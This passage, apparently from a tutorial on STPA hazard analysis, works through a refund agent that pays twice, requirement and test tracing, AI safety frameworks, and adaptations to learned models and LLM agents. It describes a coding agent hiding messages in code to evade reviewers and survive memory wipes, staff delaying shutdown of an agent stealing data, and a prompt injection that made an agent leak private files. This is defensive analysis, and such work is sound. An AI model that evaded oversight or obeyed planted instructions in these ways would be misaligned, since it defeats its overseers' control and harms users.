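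Thomas lists 14 applications of the approach between 2016 and 2024, in fields including nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and software, and reports that every one found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. Industry trials found catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems after certification but just before the aircraft entered operation, and flaws in online software about a week before they would have caused large outages. Experts on one real project took under 15 minutes to suggest causes for a scenario. However, the approach takes longer to teach, and Thomas says it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

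These results are encouraging, but they come from the person who developed the approach, and six of the 14 applications are theses or dissertations from MIT, where Thomas works. The tutorial does not report how many new scenarios were found in each application or how many proved unimportant. It also does not compare the approach with an equally long second look using the older version of step four. Almost any careful second look at a complex system will find something new, so the applications are stronger evidence that the approach is usable than that it is better than the alternatives.

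### Two payments for one claim

The refund service can pay a claim twice without any part breaking a requirement. Suppose the shop's engineers have written these:

- R1: If the agent has no confirmation 30 seconds after requesting a refund, it must send the request again.
- R2: The payment software must pay each request it receives and confirm the payment within 60 seconds.
- R3: No refund may exceed 200 dollars without a supervisor's approval.

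A customer returns a lamp that cost 150 dollars, and the payment software is running slowly:

1. At 0 seconds, the agent requests a refund. The software pays 150 dollars.
2. At 30 seconds, the agent has no confirmation, so it sends the request again. The software pays another 150 dollars.
3. At 45 seconds, the confirmation of the first payment arrives.

The agent waited 30 seconds, as R1 requires. The software paid both requests and confirmed the first one with 15 seconds to spare, as R2 requires. Neither refund exceeded 200 dollars, so R3 holds. But the shop has paid 300 dollars on a claim worth 150, which violates SC-1, the constraint that the service must pay only money the shop owes. The supervisor never sees refunds this small and so will not notice.

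The UCA is "Agent issues a refund when the shop has already refunded the claim [H-1]". The case is a feedback scenario because the first payment has gone through but the agent has not yet received the confirmation. One of Thomas's patterns covers what a controller assumes when feedback is unavailable, and this agent assumes that an unconfirmed refund was never paid. Its process model needs a third value, "requested but unconfirmed", besides "paid" and "not paid", much as the train door example needed "partly open".

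Tests of the separate parts would probably miss the problem. The agent passes if it resends a request after 30 seconds without a reply, and the software passes if it confirms a payment within 45 seconds. A test of the whole service would also pass on a quiet day, when confirmations arrive in two seconds. An FMEA could make the problem worse, because an analyst who considered a lost message might recommend resending it.

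Other methods could also find this scenario. An engineer who compared R1 and R2 might notice that 30 is less than 60, and a HAZOP team could find it by applying the guide word "more" to the confirmation time. STPA's advantage is that step four requires analysts to ask what the agent believes while it waits.

Making the payment software reject any claim it has already paid is a better fix than making the agent wait 60 seconds before resending. The longer wait would prevent this sequence as long as the software met its deadline. But if a confirmation were lost, the agent would still resend the request after 60 seconds, and the shop would still pay twice. Analysts who had considered causes both with and without a failure would see that the longer wait addresses only the cause without one.

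## Turning the results into requirements, tests and deployment decisions

To avoid paying twice for one lamp, the shop needs its payment software to reject any claim it has already paid. Suppose each request contains only an amount and an account. The software then cannot tell a resent request from a second, genuine refund to the same customer, so the engineers add two requirements:

- R4: Every refund request must carry the identifier of its claim, and a resent request must carry the same identifier as the original.
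- R5: The payment software must pay each claim identifier at most once, even if the software restarts. It must answer a repeated request with the confirmation of the first payment.

Ordinary code should attach the identifier, because an LLM might miscopy it or make up a new one. The words about restarts come from another scenario, in which the payment software restarts and repeats its last payment. Without them, a programmer might have the software send the money and then record the identifier, and a restart between those steps would still lead to a second payment. If the software instead recorded the identifier first, a restart could leave the customer with no refund [H-2]. After a restart, the software therefore has to check with the bank whether the money went out.

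### From the loss to the test

Anyone who wonders why R4 and R5 exist can follow the links up to a loss. A reviewer can check something different at each link:

| Link | Refund service | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L-3: The shop loses money | Stakeholders agree that it matters, and the team has recorded any loss it chose to ignore |
| Hazard | H-1: The refund service pays out money that the shop does not owe | It is a state of the system rather than a cause, and people inside the boundary can prevent it |
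| UCA | The agent issues a refund when the shop has already refunded the claim | It gives the true context, and it leads to H-1 |
| Loss scenario | The confirmation is slow, so the agent assumes that nobody has paid and asks again | It explains why the UCA would occur, and the real design allows it |
| Requirement | R4 and R5 | Together they block the scenario, and a programmer can tell whether the software meets them |
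| Test | Delay the confirmation and count payments | It recreates the scenario, and the old design fails it |

Reading a chain backwards is a quick way to find weak links. Berger does this for an autonomous machine that takes orders from a traffic control system. The UCA is that the system gives a drive command without adjusting it to the operating conditions. The loss scenario nearly repeats the UCA: the system fails to combine the command with the operating conditions. A reviewer should send this scenario back because it gives engineers no cause to remove.

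Berger's requirements, meant only as starting points for an imaginary site, also vary in how easy they are to test. One is that a worker's location tag "must function all times", which no test can establish. Berger also suggests a gate that admits only people wearing tags, and engineers could build and test that within days.

Leveson and Thomas add a rationale to each requirement. For example, the autobrake must never brake before touchdown because doing so could burst a tyre or cause a loss of control. An engineer who later wants to relax the rule can then see what it prevents.

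### Testing the refund agent

The main test delays each confirmation by between 0 and 60 seconds and counts the payments for a single claim. The interesting change comes at 30 seconds, when the agent resends its request, so testers choose delays on both sides of it:

| Delay | Requests from the agent | Payments under the old design | Payments under R4 and R5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 15 or 29 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
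| 31, 45 or 60 seconds | At least 2 | At least 2 | 1 |

The testers count requests as well as payments because an agent that never resends a request would also produce one payment every time. They should run the test on the old design first. If no double payment occurs, the test is not recreating the scenario.

The delays stop at 60 seconds because R2 requires a confirmation by then. A second test drops the first confirmation, and a third restarts the payment software halfway through a payment. The testers should use a copy of the service that cannot send real money, since testing can itself create hazards. Leveson and Thomas mention an Air Force test pilot, Dan Montes, who applied STPA to flight testing, where crews deliberately put aircraft under stresses that ordinary flights avoid.

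Earlier steps of the analysis exposed other problems in the refund service, which lead to four more requirements:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| R6: The payment software must refuse a refund above 200 dollars unless the supervisor has approved that claim. [H-5] | Request 201 dollars with no approval, then with approval for a different claim |
| R7: When the supervisor suspends the agent, the payment software must hold all unpaid requests until the supervisor releases or cancels them. [H-1] | Queue 40 requests, suspend the agent and check that no payment goes out |
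| R8: The supervisor must be able to unfreeze any account and must review every freeze within 24 hours. [H-3] | Freeze a test account and time how long the supervisor takes to review it |
| R9: The supervisor must receive an hourly total of refunds of 200 dollars or less. [H-1] | Issue 100 refunds of 150 dollars and check that the totals add up to 15,000 dollars |

R5 also helps R6. Without it, the agent could split a 500-dollar claim into three smaller refunds that need no approval.

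New requirements can create hazards, so the analysts have to examine those requirements too. Under R7, a supervisor who forgets the held requests will delay refunds that the shop owes [H-2]. R8 adds a control action, and a supervisor could unfreeze an account while an intruder still has the password [H-4]. Leveson and Thomas found the same pattern in TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its designers let pilots switch off the avoidance instructions because these could be distracting during takeoff. That created a scenario in which a pilot leaves the instructions off for the rest of the flight.

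Some scenarios have no good technical fix, and Leveson and Thomas assign these to the people who operate the system. In the refund service, a supervisor may approve a false claim after reading only the agent's summary. The shop can require the supervisor to open the order record each time. If that takes one minute, 300 requests a day add five hours of daily work. Managers should know this before launch, because they may have to hire a second supervisor or start with fewer customers.

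### Choosing what to fix first

A large STPA can produce hundreds or thousands of UCAs and scenarios, and the method has no built-in way to rank them. Berger describes a scoring system for UCAs, with each factor rated from 1 to 5:

score = severity × speed × uncertainty

Speed means how quickly the UCA leads to a loss, and uncertainty means how little the analysts know about it. Analysts drop low-scoring UCAs before step four. They then rank the remaining UCAs' scenarios by multiplying each UCA's score by further ratings for likelihood and uncertainty.

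This saves work, but multiplying the ratings can rank a catastrophic UCA below a fairly minor one. A UCA with the worst severity that develops slowly and is well understood scores 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, while one with a 2 on every factor scores 8. Leveson and Thomas also report that people on real projects often dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely even though the scenarios behind them were reasonable. The scores are safer for deciding what to examine first than for deciding what to leave out.

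### Watching the assumptions

R5 prevents double payment only if each returned item has a single claim identifier. If a customer writes twice about the same lamp and the agent opens two claims, the payment software will pay both while still meeting R5.

Leveson and Thomas recommend writing such assumptions down and looking for leading indicators, which are signs, visible before a loss occurs, that an assumption is failing. For example, TCAS is required to protect aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots. This requirement assumes that no commercial aircraft flies faster than 600 knots, so it would be inadequate for faster aircraft even if TCAS still met it.

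In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Safety depended on two controllers being on duty and on airlines training pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with air traffic control. According to Leveson and Thomas, the control centre had for some time left one controller alone at night, and the airline involved had long failed to provide that training. Checking for either problem could have given warning before the collision.

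For each indicator, Leveson and Thomas record the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. The refund service could start with these two:

| Assumption | How to check | When | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each returned item has one claim identifier | Search for items with two or more | Every night | Hold any unpaid duplicates, and suspend the agent if there are more than five |
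| The supervisor opens the order record before approving a refund | Compare approvals with records opened | Every week | Reduce the supervisor's workload |

The nightly search may not find the first few double payments until the money has gone, but it should find them before they add up to thousands of dollars. This helps meet SC-5, the constraint on detecting wrong payments and preventing more.

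Some checks are needed only after a particular event, which Leveson and Thomas call a signpost. An obvious signpost for the refund agent is a new version of the model, which may open duplicate claims more often than the old version did.

### What a complete chain proves

A reviewer should be able to trace each requirement back to a loss, and each scenario forward to either a requirement and a test or a recorded decision to accept the risk. If every trace is complete, every requirement has a reason and the team has responded to every scenario it wrote down. If the shop replaces its payment software, engineers can also use the traces to see that R2, R5, R6 and R7 depend on it and repeat the tests for those requirements.

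The chain does not prove that the team found every hazard. The refund analysis left out leaks of personal data, so the agent could email one customer's address to another even if every link above were perfect.

This gap matters when a company uses an STPA to support a safety case. Mylius describes a pattern in which the top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a particular context. Below it are claims that the company has prevented each loss, then each hazard, and so on down through control actions, UCAs and scenarios to evidence about safeguards. The argument at each level is that if the only losses, for example, are A, B and C, then preventing those three is enough. Each level therefore needs evidence that its list is complete. Mylius suggests that the pattern can build confidence that the case has missed no causal factors. It does help reviewers find a UCA with no scenario or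 a scenario with no safeguard, but it doesn't reveal a loss that nobody listed.

### Links to AI companies' safety frameworks

Many frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to adding safeguards when their models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. Mylius found in 2025 that the frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method.

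Mylius maps how the results of an STPA could inform 14 parts of these frameworks, and how information could flow back into the analysis. The most important links are:

| Part of the framework | What an STPA can contribute | What it can give back to the STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | UCAs and scenarios that depend on a capability show where the company needs a threshold | Thresholds help define UCAs |
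| Model evaluations | If safety depends on a limit to the model's abilities, the STPA tells evaluators what to measure | Results update controllers' process models |
| Safety cases | Scenarios help reviewers check coverage, and safeguards support the claims | No link listed |
| Emergency procedures | UCAs show where the company needs a procedure | Procedures define control actions |
| Monitoring | UCAs can reveal missing feedback | Monitoring supplies feedback |
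| Incident reports | No link listed | Real incidents support or challenge the scenarios |

These are proposals, and Mylius recommends that others work through examples of each link. One of Mylius's own UCAs might serve as an example. An AI company wipes its coding agent's memory between tasks so that the agent cannot plan an attack over several sessions. The UCA is that the agent stores information in files so that the information survives the wipe. This requires the capability to hide a message in code so that reviewers miss it but a fresh copy of the agent can find it.

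Evaluators could measure this directly by giving the agent a coding task and a random six-digit number to hide in the code. They would then give the code to a fresh copy of the agent, with no memory of the task, and ask for the number. The agent succeeds if the copy answers correctly and the reviewers noticed nothing. The copy would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the number.

The company might set the threshold at a 1% success rate. Above that, it would stop counting memory wipes as a safeguard, and it might have a trusted program rewrite the agent's code to destroy hidden messages. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the evaluators could be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, by the same calculation as for the charity's email agent.

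But the company can also use the STPA to find how often the agent has an opportunity to hide a message. An agent that tries on each of 1,000 tasks a day and succeeds 1% of the time will hide about ten messages a day. To show with 95% confidence that it would succeed less than once a year, evaluators would need about 1.1 million trials without a success. The threshold is therefore a useful trigger for new safeguards, but staying below it is poor evidence that the existing ones are enough. The company also needs to set the threshold low enough to leave time to build the new safeguards.

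The result then goes back into the analysis as feedback. "The agent cannot hide messages" becomes part of the managers' process model, along with the date and the version of the AI model. When the developers train a new version, that belief is out of date, so the analysts should add a UCA in which managers deploy the new version before anyone repeats the evaluation.

Emergency procedures are easier to derive. Another of Mylius's UCAs is that staff delay shutting down the agent after it tries to steal data. The company can respond by naming who may shut the agent down without asking permission, setting a time limit for the shutdown and holding drills to see whether staff meet it.

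### What standards and rules require

SAE International's J3187, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), explains how to apply STPA in any industry. It is a recommended practice, so following it is voluntary. Vernacchia (2025) recalls in *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* that the task force began J3187 in 2018 intending to write a standard, without understanding how SAE distinguishes standards from recommended practices. The later standard, J3307, can help a team show compliance with a contract or regulation. SAE International gives the example of a government contract that mandates STPA.

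ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor works as designed but cannot cope with the conditions. This field is called "safety of the intended functionality". In September 2023, SAE International published an appendix to J3187 on using STPA in such evaluations. SAE's guidance therefore includes STPA as an option, but SAE does not decide what ISO 21448 requires.

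A team working to ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) or UL 4600 (autonomous products) has to check whether the edition specified in its contract requires STPA. The method is required if the text uses "shall" for it, and optional if it appears only as an example in an informative annex.

The European Union's rules are the most relevant to AI companies. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission says that the code is voluntary, but that companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the part on safety and security, which applies to providers of the most advanced models.

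Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to a structured process for identifying large-scale risks to society. They must write scenarios for each risk, then model it using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The measures on identifying, modelling and accepting risk do not mention STPA, but a company could still use it and argue that it meets this standard. The scenarios from step four would fit particularly well, since signatories must base their risk models on scenarios.

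STPA would not be enough on its own. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, although a rating such as "moderate" is acceptable. They must evaluate the model, including with open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. For most risks, they must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin, which must allow for capabilities the evaluations failed to bring out. In the hidden-message example, this would mean setting the threshold below 1%.

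It is also debatable how strict a standard "state-of-the-art" sets. In *A call for better risk modelling*, written about nine months before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, Jan and Charbel argue that the best existing methods have severe flaws and that too few people are working on better ones. A company could therefore use the best method available and still have a poor risk model.

Signatories must also monitor their models after release. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office met signatories on 17 July 2026 to discuss how information about real-world use could support this monitoring and complement pre-release evaluations. A company with a list of assumptions from its STPA would already know some of what to monitor.

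## Adapting the method to machine-learned components

Monitoring can show what a trained model does, but an STPA analyst also has to explain why it might do something unsafe. In step four, the analyst looks for part of the explanation in the controller's control algorithm and process model. Engineers can point to both in an autobrake's program, but in a trained model, whatever plays these roles is spread across the parameters, and developers can interpret very little of it.

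An analyst can still usually choose between Thomas's four classes of loss scenario without examining the model's internals. Suppose the refund agent requests a second payment for the same claim. The problem is in the controller if the agent's input included the record of the first payment, and in the feedback if the record was missing. Checking the input doesn't explain why the agent requested the payment despite having the record, which engineers may need to know to fix the agent.

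To get around this, some researchers analyse the people who build and use the model, and some draw the inside of the model as part of the control structure. Others run experiments to find out when the model misbehaves, or add controls that work regardless of the model's internal state.

### PHASE and its three cases

Rismani and colleagues developed their adaptation, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), from analyses of three products: the sepsis warning for premature babies, which uses a linear model; the text-to-image platform for storyboards; and an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic patient's glucose and injects insulin automatically. Researchers in Canada are developing a dosing algorithm for the device that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They hope to adjust doses to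 each patient, because clinical trials often leave out minority patients and people with other illnesses.

For the sepsis warning, the lead author talked with two of its developers and used a published paper. For the insulin algorithm, the lead author met regularly with two reinforcement learning researchers over seven or eight months. Information on the image platform came from eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The STPA itself then took 10 to 12 hours for each of the three boundaries in the image case.

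| Product | Boundary | Hazards | UCAs | Example of a UCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Preparing data | 5 | 9 | The data team selects unsuitable clinical variables |
| | Developing the model | 5 | 12 | Developers simulate its use under unrealistic assumptions |
| | Clinical use | 3 | 12 | The system raises too many alarms |
| Insulin dosing | Operating the device | 2 | 17 | The algorithm sets too large a dose |
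| | Designing the algorithm | 2 | Not given | The developer specifies the reward badly |
| | Patient care | 2 | Not given | A physician prescribes the device to an unsuitable patient |
| Image platform | Preparing data | 3 | 22 | The responsible AI team sets filtering requirements too late |
| | Combining models | 3 | 16 | The product team sets an unsuitable threshold for blocking prompts |
| | Making a storyboard | 3 | 9 | The client gives the film-maker vague goals |

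The number of UCAs depends partly on how many control actions the analysts chose to examine, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous each product is.

Most of these UCAs are actions taken by people, which is how the analysts dealt with opacity. Developers could say who chose the data and why, regardless of what a model had learned. One hazard in the sepsis case, which an analyst can find without inspecting the model's parameters, is that the training data includes information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, a model might learn that babies whose doctors order a blood test often turn out to be infected. It would score well on past records but be useless as an early warning, since the doctor would already be worried.

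Autonomy mattered most in the insulin case, where no person stands between the algorithm and the patient once the device is running. All 17 UCAs concern doses, timing or glucose readings. The social risks appear at the design boundary, where a narrow training environment could leave out under-represented patients. A badly chosen reward could also favour a quick fall in glucose over the patient's long-term health. The analysts treated monitoring glucose as a control action, but the readings are feedback by the handbook's test of authority, so another team might count fewer UCAs.

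The complexity of the outputs made it harder to decide which actions were unsafe. A filter threshold that suits one use of an image generator may block legitimate art or let harmful images through in another. In one loss scenario, a team short of time reuses thresholds from a different product. In another, the responsible-AI team has too many reviews to finish, so the product team goes ahead with outdated filters. The analysts also noted that filters based on English words could affect how vocabulary changes, a risk they had not seen described before.

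Rismani and colleagues sort unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and failures of communication. They also add a type of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or new uses change what a model can do faster than anyone revises the safeguards. They consider such scenarios unusual in traditional STPA, but Leveson and Thomas already recommend recording assumptions and rechecking them after events such as an upgrade. The addition is therefore more a helpful prompt for AI teams than a change to the method.

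The PHASE paper claims four benefits for its method: analysts can find hazards that arise between parts, include social causes, trace harm to someone who can prevent it, and update the analysis as the system changes. The sepsis case illustrates the first and third well. An audit might find the model accurate enough, yet a doctor who trusted it too much could still miss an infection. The analyst could then trace the mistake to gaps in the data, the model, the doctor's understanding of the alarm, or a combination. The fourth benefit has the least support. The sepsis model was running only for research, without doctors using its output, and the insulin algorithm was also still at the research stage. The paper reports no second analysis after a model changed.

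The analysts carried out the standard STPA steps in all three cases and wrote the PHASE guideline afterwards, so they found every hazard in the table with standard STPA alone. The cases are decent evidence that STPA works on learned systems if analysts draw the boundaries sensibly, but they don't test whether the guideline helps analysts find more hazards.

### Drawing the development process and the network's layers

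*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to learned systems, most often vehicles. Only two of the papers modelled the development process as well as operation, and none analysed the inside of a learned component. To address these gaps, Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and represents a neural network layer by layer.

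They applied it to automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a collision is imminent and the driver does not react in time. Their version uses a deep Q-network. For each possible action, this network estimates a Q-value, the total future reward the action should bring, and the system normally takes the action with the highest estimate. They describe five UCAs:

- The developer designs an incomplete reward function.
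- The developer chooses wrong hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training.
- The braking component does not give the correct signal.
- A layer that scans the image uses too large a window or moves it in steps that are too big, so it extracts too little information.
- The network's highest estimated Q-value differs from the true maximum.

Qi and colleagues write that the original STPA cannot identify the two developer errors unless analysts model the development process. This is true if the analysis covers only the moving car. But STPA's definition of a controller does not exclude developers, and the insulin analysts found badly specified rewards with the standard steps by including the design work in the system they analyzed.

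The two UCAs inside the network are less convincing. A window size is one possible reason why the braking component gives the wrong signal, not a command that becomes dangerous in a particular context, so it belongs in step four. The resulting requirements are also weak. For the Q-value error, they include varying the training data, balancing new actions against familiar ones, and replaying past experience during training. These are common techniques, and the design already included a buffer for replaying experience. None of the requirements specifies how accurate the estimates must be, so a tester could not tell when the developers had done enough.

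Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA. Their comparison is a table in which STPA identifies hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", although DeepSTPA takes more time and is harder to use. They give no counts. The STPA results come from other researchers' analysis of a braking system, while the DeepSTPA results come from Qi and colleagues' own analysis of a reinforcement-learning braking agent, so both the analysts and the systems differ. Modelling more control actions does lead to more UCAs, as they argue, but so does any larger diagram, and the important question is whether the extra UCAs lead to a safer car.

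*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to a highway driving function that steers, accelerates and brakes. The car uses an end-to-end model, which developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands, though this one has separate modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. The analysts start from four losses and six hazards and look for UCAs in five stages, from designing the training scenes to driving on the road.

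Some of the most useful results come from the earliest stage, when developers decide which highway situations to simulate, such as cars merging from ramps. If they leave some out, the training data will be biased before training begins. Kou and colleagues also propose monitors in the car that would feed problems found on the road back into design and testing.

The UniSTPA researchers say that analysts who considered only operation would miss most of the listed UCAs, but this follows from the set-up, since most of those UCAs occur before operation begins. They also rate STPA as suited to "later phases" of development and UniSTPA as suited to the entire life cycle, although engineers can use ordinary STPA from the concept stage. They publish only some of their UCAs and report no trial comparing UniSTPA with ordinary STPA. Because the case study comes from university researchers, it is evidence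 that such an analysis is feasible, but not that carmakers do it or benefit from it.

### Testing a policy that nobody can read

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, replace part of the analysis with experiments. Their method is for policies that come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. (A method with the confusingly similar name STPA-RL does something different: it uses reinforcement learning to search for loss scenarios.)

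Analysts still begin with losses and hazards, but in step two they divide the mission into phases instead of drawing a control structure. In step four, they disturb the policy with noisy sensors, slow motors, fog or wind, and record when it fails. Developers then change the training, and the analysts repeat the process.

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 metres of its target. They trained the drone's policy for 20 million time steps, then divided the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They reported results for obstacle avoidance. In the four UCAs for this phase, the policy does not avoid an obstacle, tries to avoid one that isn't there, reacts too late, or steers too weakly.

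An analyst could have written all four before the first flight by going through the types of UCA in order. The experiments add the drone's failure rates under different conditions. With a single tree in its path, the drone succeeded in all 20 runs both in still air and in wind at 2.25 metres per second. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs at 4.5 metres per second, 11 at 9 and 8 at 18. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 18. The researchers attribute most of the failures to steering of the wrong strength. Plain STPA can suggest wind as a cause, but it cannot show that the success rate drops sharply between 4.5 and 9 metres per second.

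They also score how close the drone comes to an obstacle, using

penalty = −5 × (minimum separation − actual distance) / minimum separation.

If the minimum separation is 0.25 metres, a drone that passes 0.20 metres from the tree scores −1, and one that touches it scores −5. The score includes near misses that a success rate leaves out.

The near misses turn out to matter. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than 0.25 metres in runs that counted as successes. This violates the first safety constraint in the analysis. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, including winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. The number of runs is also too small for that conclusion. If the true failure rate were 22%, the chance of seeing no more than one failure in 20 runs would be

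0.78^20 + 20 × 0.22 × 0.78^19 ≈ 0.05.

One failure in 20 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five, counting tree collisions and other failures. The researchers added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but they leave the results for a later paper. They did not compare the method with plain STPA.

Dropping the control structure also has a drawback. A wind limit protects people only if a person or program measures the wind and keeps the drone grounded when it is too strong. In an ordinary STPA, analysts would draw that person or program as a controller and ask what happens if the forecast is wrong or the wind rises during the flight. A team could get the benefits of both approaches by keeping the control structure and using the experiments to fill in step four.

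### Putting controls around an unreliable model

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) assume that the model is unreliable and look for ways the rest of the product can prevent harm. Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, based on a real assistant inside ChatGPT. As far as they knew, that assistant's only controls were its written instructions and ChatGPT's own safeguards. There was hardly any control structure to analyse, so they used the hazards to design one.

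With an LLM suggesting ideas at each step, the analysts listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. For each hazard, they looked for controls that would prevent it, make it less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, or make the loss less severe. This gave 10 to 15 ideas per hazard. They worked out controls for three hazards: poor personalisation, no monitoring dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent for the use of their data.

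The best result came from applying steps three and four to the new controls. The first design included a dashboard but did not require anyone to look at it, and an operator who received too many alerts might stop paying attention. Hong and colleagues therefore called for automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms, and a person who checks in with the operator every month.

Hong and colleagues' choice of hazards is harder to defend. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution, which leaves little to do except build a dashboard. The hazard is that the chatbot gives bad recommendations for weeks and nobody notices. Their list also includes recommending trails in hazardous conditions, which could kill a hiker, but they did not analyze that hazard further in the example. With 50 hazards on the list, five times the handbook's limit, it is easy to lose track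 of which ones matter most. They also found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable.

The hiking hazard would suit their approach well. Ordinary code could compare each recommended trail with official closures and weather warnings, and remove any that were closed or dangerous. This would work even if the model had learned nothing about weather, so the analysts would not need to know what it had learned.

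A design for refuelling ships with hydrogen separates the learned part from the safety function even more strictly. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) trained models to estimate the leak rate and forecast how the gas will spread. Operators can use the forecast to slow the refuelling or turn on ventilation. A separate emergency shutdown, with no learned parts, closes the valves if sensors detect enough hydrogen to burn (about 4% of the air). In tests on data from a laboratory channel, the forecast was wrong by 2.5 percentage points on average when it relied on the estimated leak rate. That error is large compared with the 4% limit, which is a good reason to keep the forecast advisory.

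Flehmig and colleagues argue that the forecast adds no risk because the shutdown is independent. An STPA analyst should question this, because an operator reassured by the forecast could delay ventilation or a manual shutdown. The models also receive copies of readings from the shutdown system's own sensors, so a faulty sensor could give the operator a wrong forecast and the shutdown system a wrong reading at the same time.

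### Whether looking inside the model is component analysis again

Analyzing a neural network one layer at a time seems to be exactly what STPA's proponents object to, and for layers the objection is fair. A layer has no goal of its own and no commands to choose between, so it is not a controller in any useful sense. Training adjusts the layers together, so what one layer does depends on what the others have learned. Listing what could be wrong with each layer is in effect an FMEA of parts that meet the conditions for decomposition especially badly.

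Modules are a better place to divide a model if the signals between them have a clear meaning. In the highway driving model, an analyst could ask what happens if the perception module reports a clear lane when a car is there. But Kou and colleagues study modules trained jointly, which rewards good driving whether or not each signal keeps its original meaning. Retraining could change what "lane clear" stands for while its name and format stay the same, much as the flap engineers changed the meaning of "flaps extended". Analysts would need to check the signals again after each retraining.

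Dividing a mission into phases creates a different gap in testing. Each obstacle test in the drone study begins at a fixed distance from the tree. If a drone leaves the previous phase faster or at a worse angle than the testers assumed, it will approach the tree in a state they never tested. The testers could reduce this risk by starting each phase's tests from the positions and speeds at which runs of the previous phase ended.

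Modelling the development process does not raise the same problem, because developers are controllers. They have goals, make decisions that affect the model, and receive feedback from tests and users. Including them widens the system under analysis.

Inspecting the model is most useful when the analyst has a specific question from step four. Suppose the UCA is that the sepsis system gives no alarm while a baby is becoming ill, and the suspected cause is that the model relies on signs that a doctor suspects sepsis. Because the model is linear, its developers can check how much weight it gives to a variable such as "blood test ordered". If the model were an opaque network, they could remove that variable from old records and see whether the alarms came later or disappeared. In either case, the data team can retrain the model without the variable and measure how much warning it gives.

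## Applying the method to LLM agents and the companies that run them

The developers of a small sepsis model can remove one variable and see what changes. An LLM agent is much harder to check this way, because its input may include any email, web page or file it opens. Researchers who apply STPA to such agents therefore concentrate on what surrounds the model, such as the tools it can use and the people who can stop it. Four studies draw the boundary at different widths:

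| Study | What the researchers analysed | Boundary | Losses | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | A calendar agent | The agent and its tools | 2 in the worked example | No numbered list |
| Mylius | A research agent at an AI company | The company | 6 | 18 |
| Carlucci and colleagues | A coding agent at an AI company | The company | 6 | 8 |
| Barrett and colleagues | Any system containing AI that people oversee | A single control loop | 1 in the worked example | 1 in the worked example |

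### Turning hazards into rules on data and tool calls

An agent can cause harm through a series of tool calls that are each harmless on their own. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Agents often have good reasons to read private files and to publish code, so testing either tool alone would reveal nothing wrong.

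Their own example is the calendar agent that reveals its user's medical appointment to colleagues. It has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The researchers derive a requirement from each loss, then rewrite it as a rule that a program can enforce:

| Loss | Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Private information leaks | Emails about a change contain only essential details, with no private reasons unless the user authorises them | Event details are private to everyone not attending the event, and no email may contain data private to its recipient |
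| Attendees hear about a change too late | The agent promptly notifies all other attendees | One email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event |

An LLM might interpret "essential" and "promptly" differently each time. The rules refer only to labels on data and the order of tool calls, so ordinary code can check them.

The first rule relies on information flow control, a security technique in which software labels data and uses the labels to restrict where it can go. LLMs complicate this because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the LLM reads, and can influence anything it writes afterwards. The rule therefore also covers information derived from private data. Applied strictly, it would block even the new meeting time, which the agent chose because of the appointment. The user would have to confirm that the time is fine to share.

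Developers can forbid an action, require it, allow it freely or allow it only if the user confirms. In the example, the agent sends the first notice to each attendee without confirmation but needs the user's consent to share private details. The researchers want a program outside the agent to intercept every tool call and apply the rules, so that safety does not depend on the agent following them.

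Rules can also conflict. The researchers suggest a cautious policy that forbids the agent from sending emails once it has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so it could never send the notices that the second rule requires. Their other suggestion, hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, avoids this problem.

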